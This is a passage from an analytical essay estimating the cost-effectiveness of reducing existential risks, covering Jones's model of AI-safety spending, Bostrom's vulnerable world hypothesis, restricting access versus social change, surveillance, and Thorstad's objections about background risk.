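The estimates so far concern a donor adding money to a small field. The economist Charles Jones takes the position of a country deciding how much of its income to spend. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, describes the chance of extinction with this formula:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α is how effective the spending is. The exponential term shrinks towards zero as spending grows, so the risk falls quickly at first and then levels off at (1 − φ)δ₀, the part that spending cannot remove.

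In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over roughly the next decade and spending could remove half of it. Jones chooses α by asking how much of the removable half would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP, and assumes that the answer is half. The exponential term is then 0.5:

risk after spending a year's GDP = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5 = 0.75%

The spending therefore removes 25 basis points of risk. U.S. GDP is about $85,000 per person, or around $29 trillion for 340 million people, so the average cost is roughly $1.2 trillion per basis point. The first dollars are somewhat more effective, at about $840 billion per basis point.

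Even at such prices, Jones concludes that reducing the risk is worth spending money on, because American agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

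In Jones's baseline, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if future generations are given no weight. When he varies the inputs across 10 million simulations, the average optimal spending is 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations, the best choice is to spend nothing, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

However, the 15.8% doesn't fit the rest of the calculation. Over ten years it comes to about $134,000 per person, more than the $100,000 it would be worth to remove the risk entirely. According to Jones's formula, spending that much would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%, which is worth around $33,000 per person.

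The discrepancy arises because the January 2025 draft, which Jones labelled preliminary, counts ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. If both calculations cover ten years, the first dollar buys about 42 cents of benefit in the baseline case, and the best amount to spend is zero.

The correction weakens the argument for large spending but does not defeat it. With the other inputs unchanged, some spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, slightly below the AI experts' 3%. At a risk of 10%, Ord's figure for AI, optimal spending in the corrected model is the original 15.8% of GDP. Giving weight to future people also justifies more spending. Jones considers a modest version that triples the value of what extinction would destroy. In the corrected model, this makes it worth spending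 about 2.7% of GDP a year on a 1% risk.

Counting people in other countries matters even more. Spending $85,000 per American to cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point costs $34 million per expected American life saved, well above the $10 million benchmark. But extinction would kill everyone, and the same programme costs about $1.5 million per expected life saved when all 8 billion people are counted. If the American government valued foreign lives at even a fifth of American ones, the programme would be worthwhile on average.

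### Why donors' estimates are so much lower

The earlier comparison with resilient foods estimated that AI safety costs $10 million to $5 billion per basis point of risk removed, hundreds to many thousands of times less than Jones's estimate. Different assumptions about the level of risk explain part of the gap. But even with Jones's 1% risk, Denkenberger and colleagues' mean assumptions imply that a $6 million research career removes about 0.02 basis points, which is $300 million per basis point. Excluding the credit for extra recruits raises the cost to about $690 million per basis point.

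Most of the remaining gap comes from the shape of the returns curve. Jones's formula has no unusually cheap opportunities at the start, so the first million dollars reduces risk by almost exactly as much per dollar as the first hundred billion. Under logarithmic returns, early spending reduces risk by much more per dollar. Suppose spending over the decade rises from $1 billion to $29 trillion, which is almost 15 doublings, and this increase again removes 25 basis points of risk. Each doubling then removes about 1.7 basis points, and the marginal price at $1 billion is about $410 million per basis point, roughly a two-thousandth of Jones's starting price.

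The choice of curve made little difference to the price within a single doubling, but it makes an enormous difference here because a philanthropic budget is so much smaller than a year's GDP. Logarithmic returns seem more realistic for a donor, since a small field usually has some good researchers and obvious projects without funding. Jones's curve may suit a national programme better, although nobody has spent close to a year's GDP on AI safety, so there is no evidence of what that would achieve.

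The two kinds of estimate also count different costs. A donor's estimate might include a $5 million grant to develop a safety method but leave out the billions that companies lose by using it or by delaying a product. Jones considers everything society gives up. A government needs to include those costs when it decides whether to require the method. A donor who cares only about risk reduced per philanthropic dollar can leave them out, although high costs make companies less likely to cooperate.

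### Could safety work raise the risk?

Safety research can make AI more useful and therefore more profitable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it follow instructions better. This reduces some kinds of misbehaviour but also makes the model easier to sell. The extra revenue can pay for larger models, and a more obedient model can speed up AI research.

The earlier assumptions about the value of time show how this could cancel the benefit. Suppose a new method cuts a 3% extinction risk by one hundredth, or 3 basis points, but brings dangerous capabilities forward by two weeks. If an extra year of preparation would cut the risk by a tenth, losing two weeks adds about 1.2 basis points of risk, and the method still reduces risk overall. If an extra year would halve the risk, losing two weeks adds almost 6 basis points, and the method makes extinction more likely.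 People who place a very high value on delay should therefore be especially careful about funding research with commercial uses.

Defenders of such research can reply that the methods may be necessary, since a powerful system that doesn't follow instructions is dangerous too. They can also say that companies have strong reasons to develop profitable methods anyway, so a donor's grant may hardly change the timing. But in that case, the grant would also hardly change when the safety benefit arrives. The strongest candidates for funding are therefore methods that reduce risk but that companies can't easily sell.

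The other danger is false reassurance. Suppose a test catches half of all dangerous models, and the company keeps those out of use, but drops other precautions for models that pass. If dropping them doubles the chance of disaster from the dangerous models that the test misses, the test has no benefit, and if it more than doubles that chance, the test does harm.

METR's reviews show both how this could happen and how to make it less likely. Jurkovic and colleagues explained that they agreed the risk was low mainly because capabilities were limited, so their agreement doesn't justify companies becoming less careful as models improve. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude from the independent experts' agreement that the safeguards work. Evaluators can also say in advance which new capabilities would invalidate their conclusion, though donors can't guarantee that companies would respond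 to such a warning.

A more general objection is that safety work gives companies a respectable reason to race. If careful developers must be at the frontier to influence the industry, as Amodei argues, each has a reason to build more capable systems before its rivals do. Calvin's list of criticisms includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepts that the company could have handled that comment better, but he stands by the strategy. He argues that Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety far outweigh the criticisms.

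Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without safety-focused companies, so their overall effect is a matter of judgement. The objection applies less to independent evaluators or groups preparing international agreements, because they do not need to build frontier models.

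## Preventing misuse versus changing social conditions

A funder worried about a deliberate catastrophe can try to restrict access to dangerous materials and tools, as DNA synthesis screening does. The funder can also try to reduce the number of people who would want to misuse them, by working against the hatred, poverty or political rivalry that might motivate them. People often argue for restricting access because a government can monitor a few hundred suppliers, while nobody knows how to make eight billion people peaceful. If they are right, a dollar spent on restrictions should usually reduce risk more than one spent on social change.

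### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers a future technology that would let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. Some people would use it even if they suffered greatly for it, out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

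Bostrom argues that halving this group might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it about equally likely that one person could kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today, as the devastation of civilisation. That would take about 1,200, 120, 12, two or one attackers, respectively.

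Suppose 1,000 people are willing and able to attack. They could devastate civilisation in four of those five cases. If a programme persuades half of them to give up, the other 500 could still do it in the same four cases, and even 100 could do it in three.

A formula gives the general result. Assume that the number of attackers required is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, an assumption called a log-uniform prior. Let A be the number of people willing and able to attack, M the smallest number that might be enough, and k the number of orders of magnitude between the smallest and largest possibilities. As long as A lies within that range:

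chance of devastation = log₁₀(A ÷ M) ÷ k

Halving A reduces the numerator by log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, so the chance falls by 0.301 ÷ k, where k is the number of orders of magnitude the uncertainty covers. That is a fall of about 10 percentage points if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, and about 5 if it covers six.

These numbers match Bostrom's, but his are relative cuts in the risk, while the formula gives cuts in percentage points. The two measures agree only if devastation was almost certain initially. If its initial chance was 50% and the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, a fall of 10 percentage points removes a fifth of the risk, twice Bostrom's higher figure.

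### Restricting access has to work a hundredfold

The number of people willing and able to attack depends equally on both conditions:

A = world population × share who are willing × share of the willing who are able

Halving the share of people who are able to attack therefore also lowers the chance of devastation by only 0.301 ÷ k. On this calculation, restricting access is better than changing minds only if it can shrink the number of attackers by a much larger factor.

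| Cut in the number of willing and able attackers | Fall in the chance of devastation, three orders of magnitude | Fall, six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10 points | 5 points |
| Tenfold | 33 points | 17 points |
| Hundredfold | 67 points | 33 points |

Cutting access to such a technology a hundredfold reduces risk about 6.6 times as much as halving the number of people willing to misuse it, however wide the uncertainty. To compare costs using hypothetical figures, suppose that the technology has a 1% chance of appearing this century, that one devastation in ten would be an existential catastrophe, and that the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing people would then remove 1 basis point of existential risk, and cutting access a hundredfold would remove 6.7. If each programme costs $1 billion, social change costs $1 billion per basis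 point and restriction costs about $150 million. Restriction reduces more risk per dollar as long as it costs less than about 6.6 times as much as the social programme.

A hundredfold cut in access is conceivable because technical skills and equipment are so unevenly spread. Bostrom points out that a new technology may at first require specialised equipment, so only people with the right training in a particular type of laboratory could misuse it. A rule that kept a dangerous technique inside laboratories employing 10,000 people instead of a million would cut access a hundredfold. Halving murderous hatred across the world would be an extraordinary success for a social programme, but it would be only a twofold reduction.

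However, the calculation describes a world in which many people already have the means to attack. When one attacker would be enough and such people are very rare, the result is different. If the expected number of successful attackers this century is λ, and they act independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−λ)

Halving λ from 10 lowers the chance of an attack only from 99.995% to 99.3%, but halving it from 0.01 cuts the chance roughly in half, from about 1% to 0.5%. The second case looks much more like the present, since even the biology experts in the 2022 tournament put the extinction risk from engineered pathogens at only 1%.

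Halving the number of willing people might remove about half of today's deliberate risk. A hundredfold cut in access would remove 99% of it, which is only about twice as much. Under these conditions, restricting access reduces more risk per dollar only if it costs less than about twice as much as the social programme. The two benefits also can't be added together, because after a hundredfold cut in access, halving the number of willing people removes only another 0.5% of the original risk.

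### Metal detectors and hijackings

Criminologists have studied restrictions of this kind for decades as situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce opportunities for crime and raise the risk of being caught, without trying to change the criminal's character. Airport security is a useful test because governments introduced it at a known time and hijackings are easy to count. American airports began installing metal detectors and screening passengers in the early 1970s. The economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings in the three years after 1973, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

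That finding covers only hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to see whether terrorists switched to other methods. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. According to the University of Alabama, terrorists replaced hijackings with similarly complicated attacks one for one.

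A 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley combined five studies of airport security. According to the summary in CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice guide to what works in crime prevention, the average effect was about six fewer hijackings and about seven more attacks of other kinds in each period studied. The combined effect on all attacks was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so the five are not independent tests, and none covers the security introduced after 2001.

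*A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) notes that research on ordinary crime finds switching far from inevitable. Whether offenders switch depends on the details of the crime, and prevention in one place often reduces crime in unprotected places too.

For a funder concerned with extinction, the method an attacker switches to matters. A group that cannot get a pathogen and builds a bomb instead may kill many people, but it won't kill everyone, so the restriction has worked even though the number of attacks is unchanged. Switching can also make things worse. According to the US National Science Foundation, which funded some of this research, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but the harm to people was greater.

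Switching is harmful when attackers move to another equally deadly route, such as a supplier in a country without screening. Suppose a restriction blocks 99% of would-be attackers, but one in five of those it blocks finds another way to the same pathogen. About 21% of the attackers then remain, so the restriction reduces their number less than fivefold instead of a hundredfold. If the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, the chance of devastation falls by 23 percentage points instead of 67. To get close to a hundredfold reduction, a funder has to close nearly every route, and the airport studies give little reason to expect a single measure to do so.

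### Poverty, politics and persuasion

The case against social programmes is strongest for those that try to prevent terrorism by reducing poverty. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) compared 129 Hezbollah fighters who died in action with Lebanese people of similar age. About 28% of the fighters came from poor families, compared with 33% of the population, and the fighters were more likely to have attended secondary school. Krueger and Malečková concluded that poverty and lack of education have little direct connection with terrorism and suggested that political conditions and long-standing feelings of indignity matter more.

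A funder should therefore not expect economic growth to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass death. Growth might even give more of them the education needed to build a weapon. But the study compares Hezbollah members with their neighbours, and Hezbollah has political aims that it could not achieve if everyone died. People who want to kill everyone are a much smaller and stranger group, and there is almost no systematic evidence about them.

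If politics matters more than income, political changes may be more promising than economic ones. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies create a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković recommends limiting totalitarianism and helping people leave extremist movements. He argues that these measures could help even if some dangerous people remained, because they could delay a catastrophe and because many attacks probably require a minimum number of people working together.

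A novel can illustrate this idea but can't show how common such people are. The evidence on deradicalisation programmes is not much better. Few evaluations compare participants with similar people who did not take part, so a low rate of return to violence may only mean that the programme accepted people who were already prepared to leave. Researchers know more about the effects of metal detectors, partly because hijackings are easier to count than changes in belief. The lack of good studies on persuasion does not prove that it fails.

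In some cases a funder can cheaply influence motives in a small group. If only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse a new technique, Bostrom thinks closer screening of job applicants could make a real difference in the first few years. Screening changes who has access rather than anyone's character, so the two strategies can be hard to distinguish.

### When the ingredients are everywhere

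Bostrom does not think restricting access always works. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban glass and confiscate batteries, but pieces of glass would lie around for years and some people would hide what they had. Keeping the method secret would fail too, because other scientists would rediscover it.

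Real nuclear weapons are easier to control because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Knowing how to build a bomb is much less of an obstacle. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for someone who already had the plutonium. More than 70 years after Hiroshima, Bostrom counted nine nuclear-armed states and no other group believed ever to have had a bomb. Few if any dangerous technologies have been kept from small groups more completely.

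In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg compares attempts to ban or control technologies and finds that they tend to succeed when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when a single authority can make and enforce the decision. Few people wanted human reproductive cloning, so bans on it have held. Recreational drugs remain widely available despite decades of enforcement, because many people want them and small hidden laboratories can make them. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and failed, because people could send the code anywhere over the internet.

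None of the bans Sandberg examined was watertight. He selected his cases, so they can't give a success rate, but they suggest how a funder might judge a proposed restriction. The companies that sell gene-length DNA are still few enough to inspect. If cheap benchtop machines spread, people could make their own DNA, and it would become much harder to control, more like drugs or encryption. Bostrom therefore suggested that a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a machine.

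The low demand for reproductive cloning also complicates the argument that access is easier to change than motives, because restrictions are cheap to enforce when almost nobody wants to break them. The strong taboo against biological weapons may be preventing some of the misuse that a funder would otherwise think the controls prevented, and paying to maintain that taboo could be a good use of money.

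### Surveillance

If anyone could get the means, governments would have to stop people while they were still preparing. Bostrom concludes that general protection against this kind of technology would require monitoring everyone, everywhere, at all times. He describes a system in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers decide whether to intervene. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

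That is still about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people, or $83 trillion by 2100. Even if the system removed the whole 1% extinction risk that the biology experts gave engineered pathogens, it would cost $830 billion per basis point, more than three times the figure for the $250 billion health programme under the same forecast. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing crime. If it did, its main drawback would be political.

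He acknowledges that such a system could help a despotic regime protect itself from rebellion, and does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. If the system raised the chance of permanent worldwide oppression by one percentage point, it would cancel the benefit of removing a 1% risk of extinction, since both are existential catastrophes.

In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that this danger deserves far more attention. They note that governments have often used emergencies to take powers they later kept. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Cremer and Kemp find little or no evidence that the mass surveillance that followed has prevented terrorist attacks there. They add that the organisations most likely to create dangerous technologies, such as armed forces and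 large technology companies, are often the ones that control surveillance, so watching the public would not restrain them.

Ćirković adds that surveillance could radicalise people and so create more attackers. The log-uniform assumption weakens that objection, because it implies that doubling the number of people willing to attack adds little risk, just as halving it removes little. If surveillance cuts the number of people able to attack tenfold but doubles the number willing, the number of attackers falls fivefold. The chance of devastation then falls by 23 percentage points instead of 33 if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude. When attackers are very rare, however, doubling the number willing doubles the risk, and the objection becomes much more serious.

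Nielsen asks whether someone could design surveillance that detects catastrophic plots while protecting liberty at least as well as today's laws do. He is encouraged that most past systems had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious room to improve on them. He offers no design, so for now a funder could pay for research on the question but not for a system that would lower the risk. Screening DNA orders is far less intrusive, because it checks a few purchases rather than monitoring everyone's daily life.

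### Reducing the harm an attack does

Besides changing motives and limiting access, a third option is to make society harder to destroy. Cremer and Kemp complain that most writers on existential risk concentrate on hazards, such as pathogens or weapons, and neglect exposure and vulnerability. Climate scientists and disaster planners treat these as separate parts of a risk. A hazard is the thing that could do harm, exposure is who or what it could affect, and vulnerability is how badly it would hurt them. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it disabled infrastructure that much of the world depends on.

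Their criticism fits the log-uniform formula. If respirators and early warning cut the deaths from any given attack to a tenth, the same devastation would require ten times as many attackers, so its probability falls by exactly as much as if nine-tenths of the attackers had disappeared. A funder can therefore compare all three strategies by the factor of risk reduction each achieves per dollar. Lower vulnerability also helps against accidents and natural outbreaks, where nobody's motives or access matter.

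Cremer and Kemp also doubt that priorities should be set by predicting which single hazard could kill everyone, since disasters interact and can spread from one system to another. This seems a fair warning about the estimates for individual risks, but a funder cannot use it to choose between the many ways of making society less fragile, and Cremer and Kemp do not estimate the cost of any of them. Rough cost estimates exist for some resilience projects, such as stockpiled respirators and resilient foods, but not for broad aims such as reducing inequality.

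One proposal is for citizens' assemblies and other democratic bodies to judge which risks are worth taking and which precautions are acceptable. That might make harmful precautions less likely, but the evidence cited to show that democracies make better decisions comes from other areas, such as preventing famine and avoiding war.

### Broad and targeted interventions

Education, better government and peace might reduce many risks at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Beckstead (2013), in his philosophy dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, calls such efforts broad and contrasts them with targeted ones. Improving education for talented young people is broad, preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth is targeted, and many projects fall somewhere between. In a talk the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far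 future*, he described the choice as between preparing for specific challenges and building humanity's general capacity to deal with whatever comes.

Most social change is broad and most restrictions are targeted, but there are exceptions. A crisis hotline between two nuclear powers, for example, improves a political relationship but has one specific purpose. The Effective Altruism Forum article *Broad vs. narrow interventions* separates two features that people often confuse: the number of paths from a project to lower risk, and the number of steps in each path. Promoting peace has many paths and many steps, while a law on DNA synthesis has few paths but may still need many steps before it stops an attacker.

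The main argument for broad work is historical. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel about telephones and wants future people to have good ones. Drafting designs would be useless, but teaching or defending science might help. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman of the same period who spends his life trying to prevent the end of the world by researching the Devil. He would have done more good by contributing to science or economic growth.

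Toby Ord replies, according to the EA Forum's summary, that people in earlier centuries did not face today's dangers. Most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the middle of the 20th century, so people can work on those technologies directly. For example, regulators can inspect DNA companies, which did not exist in 1500. The historical argument is stronger for risks that are still hypothetical, such as those from atomically precise manufacturing, because a detailed plan could easily address a different machine from the one that gets built.

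Ord also points out that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted work. If returns are logarithmic, broad work with 10,000 times the spending would have to remove 10,000 times as much risk per doubling as targeted work to be equally cost-effective. If doubling targeted spending would cut a risk by just 0.1%, doubling broad spending would have to cut it by 1,000%, which is impossible.

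This is a strong argument against giving more money to schools in general to prevent extinction. It doesn't rule out every broad project, because the total includes enormous budgets for things that have almost nothing to do with a given project. For instance, research on how people leave apocalyptic cults is a form of social change, but the world spends very little on it. When comparing it with screening or respirators, the funder should use the amount spent on that kind of research rather than on education or peace.

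### What the argument implies for each risk

Restricting access makes the most sense for stopping individuals and small groups from using engineered pathogens. Those who would try are rare and hard to identify, most would need materials or equipment that they can't make themselves, and without these they may have no equally deadly alternative. State weapons programmes do not depend on commercial suppliers, so inspections, deterrence and better relations between governments are more useful against them.

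Deliberately built nanotechnology weapons would resemble pathogens in some ways. If dangerous factories could copy themselves cheaply, many people might eventually be able to make such weapons, and persuading half of them not to would achieve little. Drexler has suggested factories that can make only a limited range of safe products, which would build the restriction on access into the machine. This restriction would be easiest to establish before self-copying factories spread, but nobody can build one yet, so a funder cannot test whether the limits would hold.

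The argument is weak for nuclear war, because the governments most likely to fight one already have the weapons. There are so few of these governments that their motives matter a great deal. If two rivals each have a 0.2% yearly chance of starting a nuclear war with the other, a lasting reconciliation would remove the combined 0.4% risk without changing the rest of the world's population. Bostrom similarly says that the danger would be much smaller if hostile nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks this would be difficult to achieve, but less difficult than reforming almost everyone who might want to destroy the world. Controls on plutonium remain valuable against terrorists, but a single terrorist bomb threatens humanity's survival mainly if it sets off a war between states.

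The argument has no implications for misaligned AI, where nobody intends the harm. Keeping malicious customers away from a model does not prevent a well-meaning developer's system from pursuing the wrong goals. The closer parallel is another of Bostrom's cases, in which Manhattan Project scientists calculate a 1% chance that a nuclear test will ignite the atmosphere. They might go ahead anyway for fear that Germany will get the bomb first. The danger in that case comes from competition, and the remedies are agreements between rivals and better knowledge of the risk.

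A government could restrict access to the computing power needed to build advanced AI, but that requires a separate argument because it would mostly stop ordinary developers. Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban are only partly met. The data centres are large, expensive and visible, but many companies and states badly want what they produce. Cremer and Kemp wrote in 2021 that they had not seen a convincing reason why people worried about existential risk were much more willing to consider stopping dangerous research in biology than in AI.

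Suppose ten companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster with misaligned AI. The total risk is about 10%, and even perfect screening of customers would not reduce it. Limiting development to five companies would reduce it to about 5%, provided that the remaining five did not become more reckless.

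## Why the estimates can mislead

An error can change which field a funder should prefer if it affects one field more than another. If an error makes reducing risk look ten times cheaper than it is in every field, the ranking stays the same, but the error may change whether any of the fields is a better buy than malaria nets.

### Background risk

Preventing one catastrophe does not guarantee a long future, because another may follow. A project's background risk is all the existential risk it leaves in place, now and in later centuries. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that neglecting background risk is one reason people have overvalued risk reduction by many orders of magnitude.

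His *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving the present century is then worth that century plus all the later ones humanity can expect:

value of surviving this century = v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + ... = v ÷ r

With a risk of 20% per century, that comes to five centuries. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so

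value of the project = f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Eliminating it entirely would be worth only one century.

A basis point is a fixed amount of risk rather than a fraction of the background risk, so the value of removing one is 0.0001 × v ÷ r, which falls as background risk rises. Removing one is worth a hundredth as much if the risk is 20% per century as if it is 0.2%. People who want more spending on existential risk often stress how high the risk is, but Thorstad points out that doing so weakens their case in this model.

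The correction greatly changes Millett and Snyder-Beattie's result for the $250 billion health programme. They assumed that extinction would cost 10¹⁶ life-years. With 10 billion people, a century contains 10¹² life-years, so at a total risk of 20% per century only 5 × 10¹² are at stake. In their best case, the programme removes 1% of a 2% risk, or 0.0002:

cost per life-year = $250 billion ÷ (0.0002 × 5 × 10¹²) = $250

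The original figure was $0.125. Every other figure for the programme also rises 2,000-fold:

| Model of biological risk | Original cost per life-year | Cost with 20% total risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Power law | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| Accidents and misuse | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

(Thorstad puts the top of the survey range at $1,000 because he takes the lowest survey risk to be 0.5% instead of 0.05%.) He compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. The programme's best case was 800 times better than that benchmark and is now two and a half times worse.

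This objection is strong against the health programme but much weaker against cheaper projects. On the biology experts' forecast, the DNA synthesis screening project would cost $640 million per basis point, which is still only $1.28 per life-year with 20% background risk. On the superforecasters' forecast, it would cost $128 per life-year, slightly more than the health benchmark.

Background risk doesn't change the ranking of the fields if their benefits last equally long. If they don't, the ranking can change, but only modestly at high levels of risk. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, while the same cut in every future century's risk is worth only five-ninths of one. Very few projects could have such a lasting effect. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of Rethink Priorities' research on these questions, reports a suggestion that cuts in risk are unlikely to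 last more than 50 years, partly because someone else might soon have done the same thing.

### Cumulative risk and the time of perils

Small risks add up over a long future. The cumulative risk over n centuries is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If existential risk is 20% per century, the cumulative risk reaches 89% after ten centuries. Thorstad thinks that writers who calculate enormous benefits often confuse cumulative risk with the risk in one century. Bostrom, for example, multiplied 10¹⁶ future lives by a cut in existential risk of one in 100 million, and got 100 million lives. Thorstad argues that if those lives are spread over a billion years, the cut has to be in the cumulative risk of the whole period. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million, which is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. People alive today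 have little control over the risk in the distant future.

Humanity's expected future can be very long even if its chance of lasting a billion years is small. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk per thousand years. At that level, humanity would have only a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years, but it would last about 100 million years on average. Whether safety this century is worth a great deal therefore depends on how low the risk eventually falls.

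The main reply to Thorstad is that it will fall a long way. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which he traces to Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and will be fairly safe once it has learned. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and S is the value of the safe future that follows, then

value of the project = f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

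The second term can be very large, because S is roughly v divided by the later risk. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period. If the danger never ended, the cut would be worth 0.1 centuries.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
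| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The project has enormous value only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts both. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude. He considers greater unity between countries as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction.

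Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise argument, from economics. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a society that allocates its resources well will spend a growing share of them on safety. Under some conditions, risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most of the worry is about new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards the Earth. Countries may also underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations.

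These are good reasons for giving the hypothesis a low probability, but even a low probability may change the estimate substantially. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. If it falls, humanity can expect to last 10,000 centuries after surviving this one, which gives the 10¹⁶ life-years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Averaged over both possibilities, about 10¹⁴ life-years are at stake, and the health programme's best case costs $12 per life-year, compared with $250 if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

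That result depends almost entirely on an unlikely future, which some people consider a bad basis for decisions. Assumptions about growth widen the range further. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about Rethink Priorities' research, Clatterbuck (2024) reports that the future is worth 110 million times as much in a scenario where a time of perils is followed by very fast growth as in one where risk and value per century stay constant.

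### If aligned AI would end the danger

For most comparisons, the time of perils hypothesis changes the size of the estimates but not their ranking, because humanity has the same chance of reaching the safe period whether a funder prevents a pandemic or a nuclear war. The ranking could change if an intervention would itself end the danger. Some people expect this of AI that reliably pursues its developers' intended goals, because it could help control every other risk, and Thorstad leaves that possibility open.

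Suppose the risk is 20% per century unless somebody builds aligned AI in this one, which would lower all later risk to 0.1%. Surviving is then worth 1,000 centuries with aligned AI and five without it. An alignment project that turns a basis point of AI catastrophe into a basis point of aligned AI gains 1,000 centuries for each world it saves. A biosecurity project gains a mixture of the two, because some of the worlds it saves will get aligned AI anyway:

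| Chance of aligned AI if humanity survives | Average value of a world saved from a pandemic | Advantage of the alignment project per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 centuries | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 105 centuries | 10 times |
| 1% | 15 centuries | 67 times |

The special case for AI safety is therefore weak if alignment will probably succeed anyway, and strong if success is unlikely. If it is strong, the price per basis point understates the value of alignment work, and a biosecurity project that looks several times cheaper could still be a worse use of money. However, a project that only prevents an AI disaster, for example by delaying dangerous systems, doesn't have this advantage unless it also makes aligned AI more likely.

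### Catastrophes without recovery

The ranking can also change if disasters short of extinction permanently reduce the population. Parfit's argument for treating extinction as uniquely bad relies on the assumption that the survivors of a smaller disaster would rebuild. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) test that assumption with economists' models of how many children people have.

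They compare disasters by a long-term value ratio:

ratio = percentage of all present and future lives lost ÷ percentage of present lives lost

Extinction has a ratio of exactly 1, and a smaller disaster has a ratio below 1 if the population recovers. The ratio measures cost-effectiveness only if governments care about people alive now and already divide their spending so that an extra dollar on any risk protects the same number of them. In that case, a donor who cares about all generations should add money where the ratio is highest.

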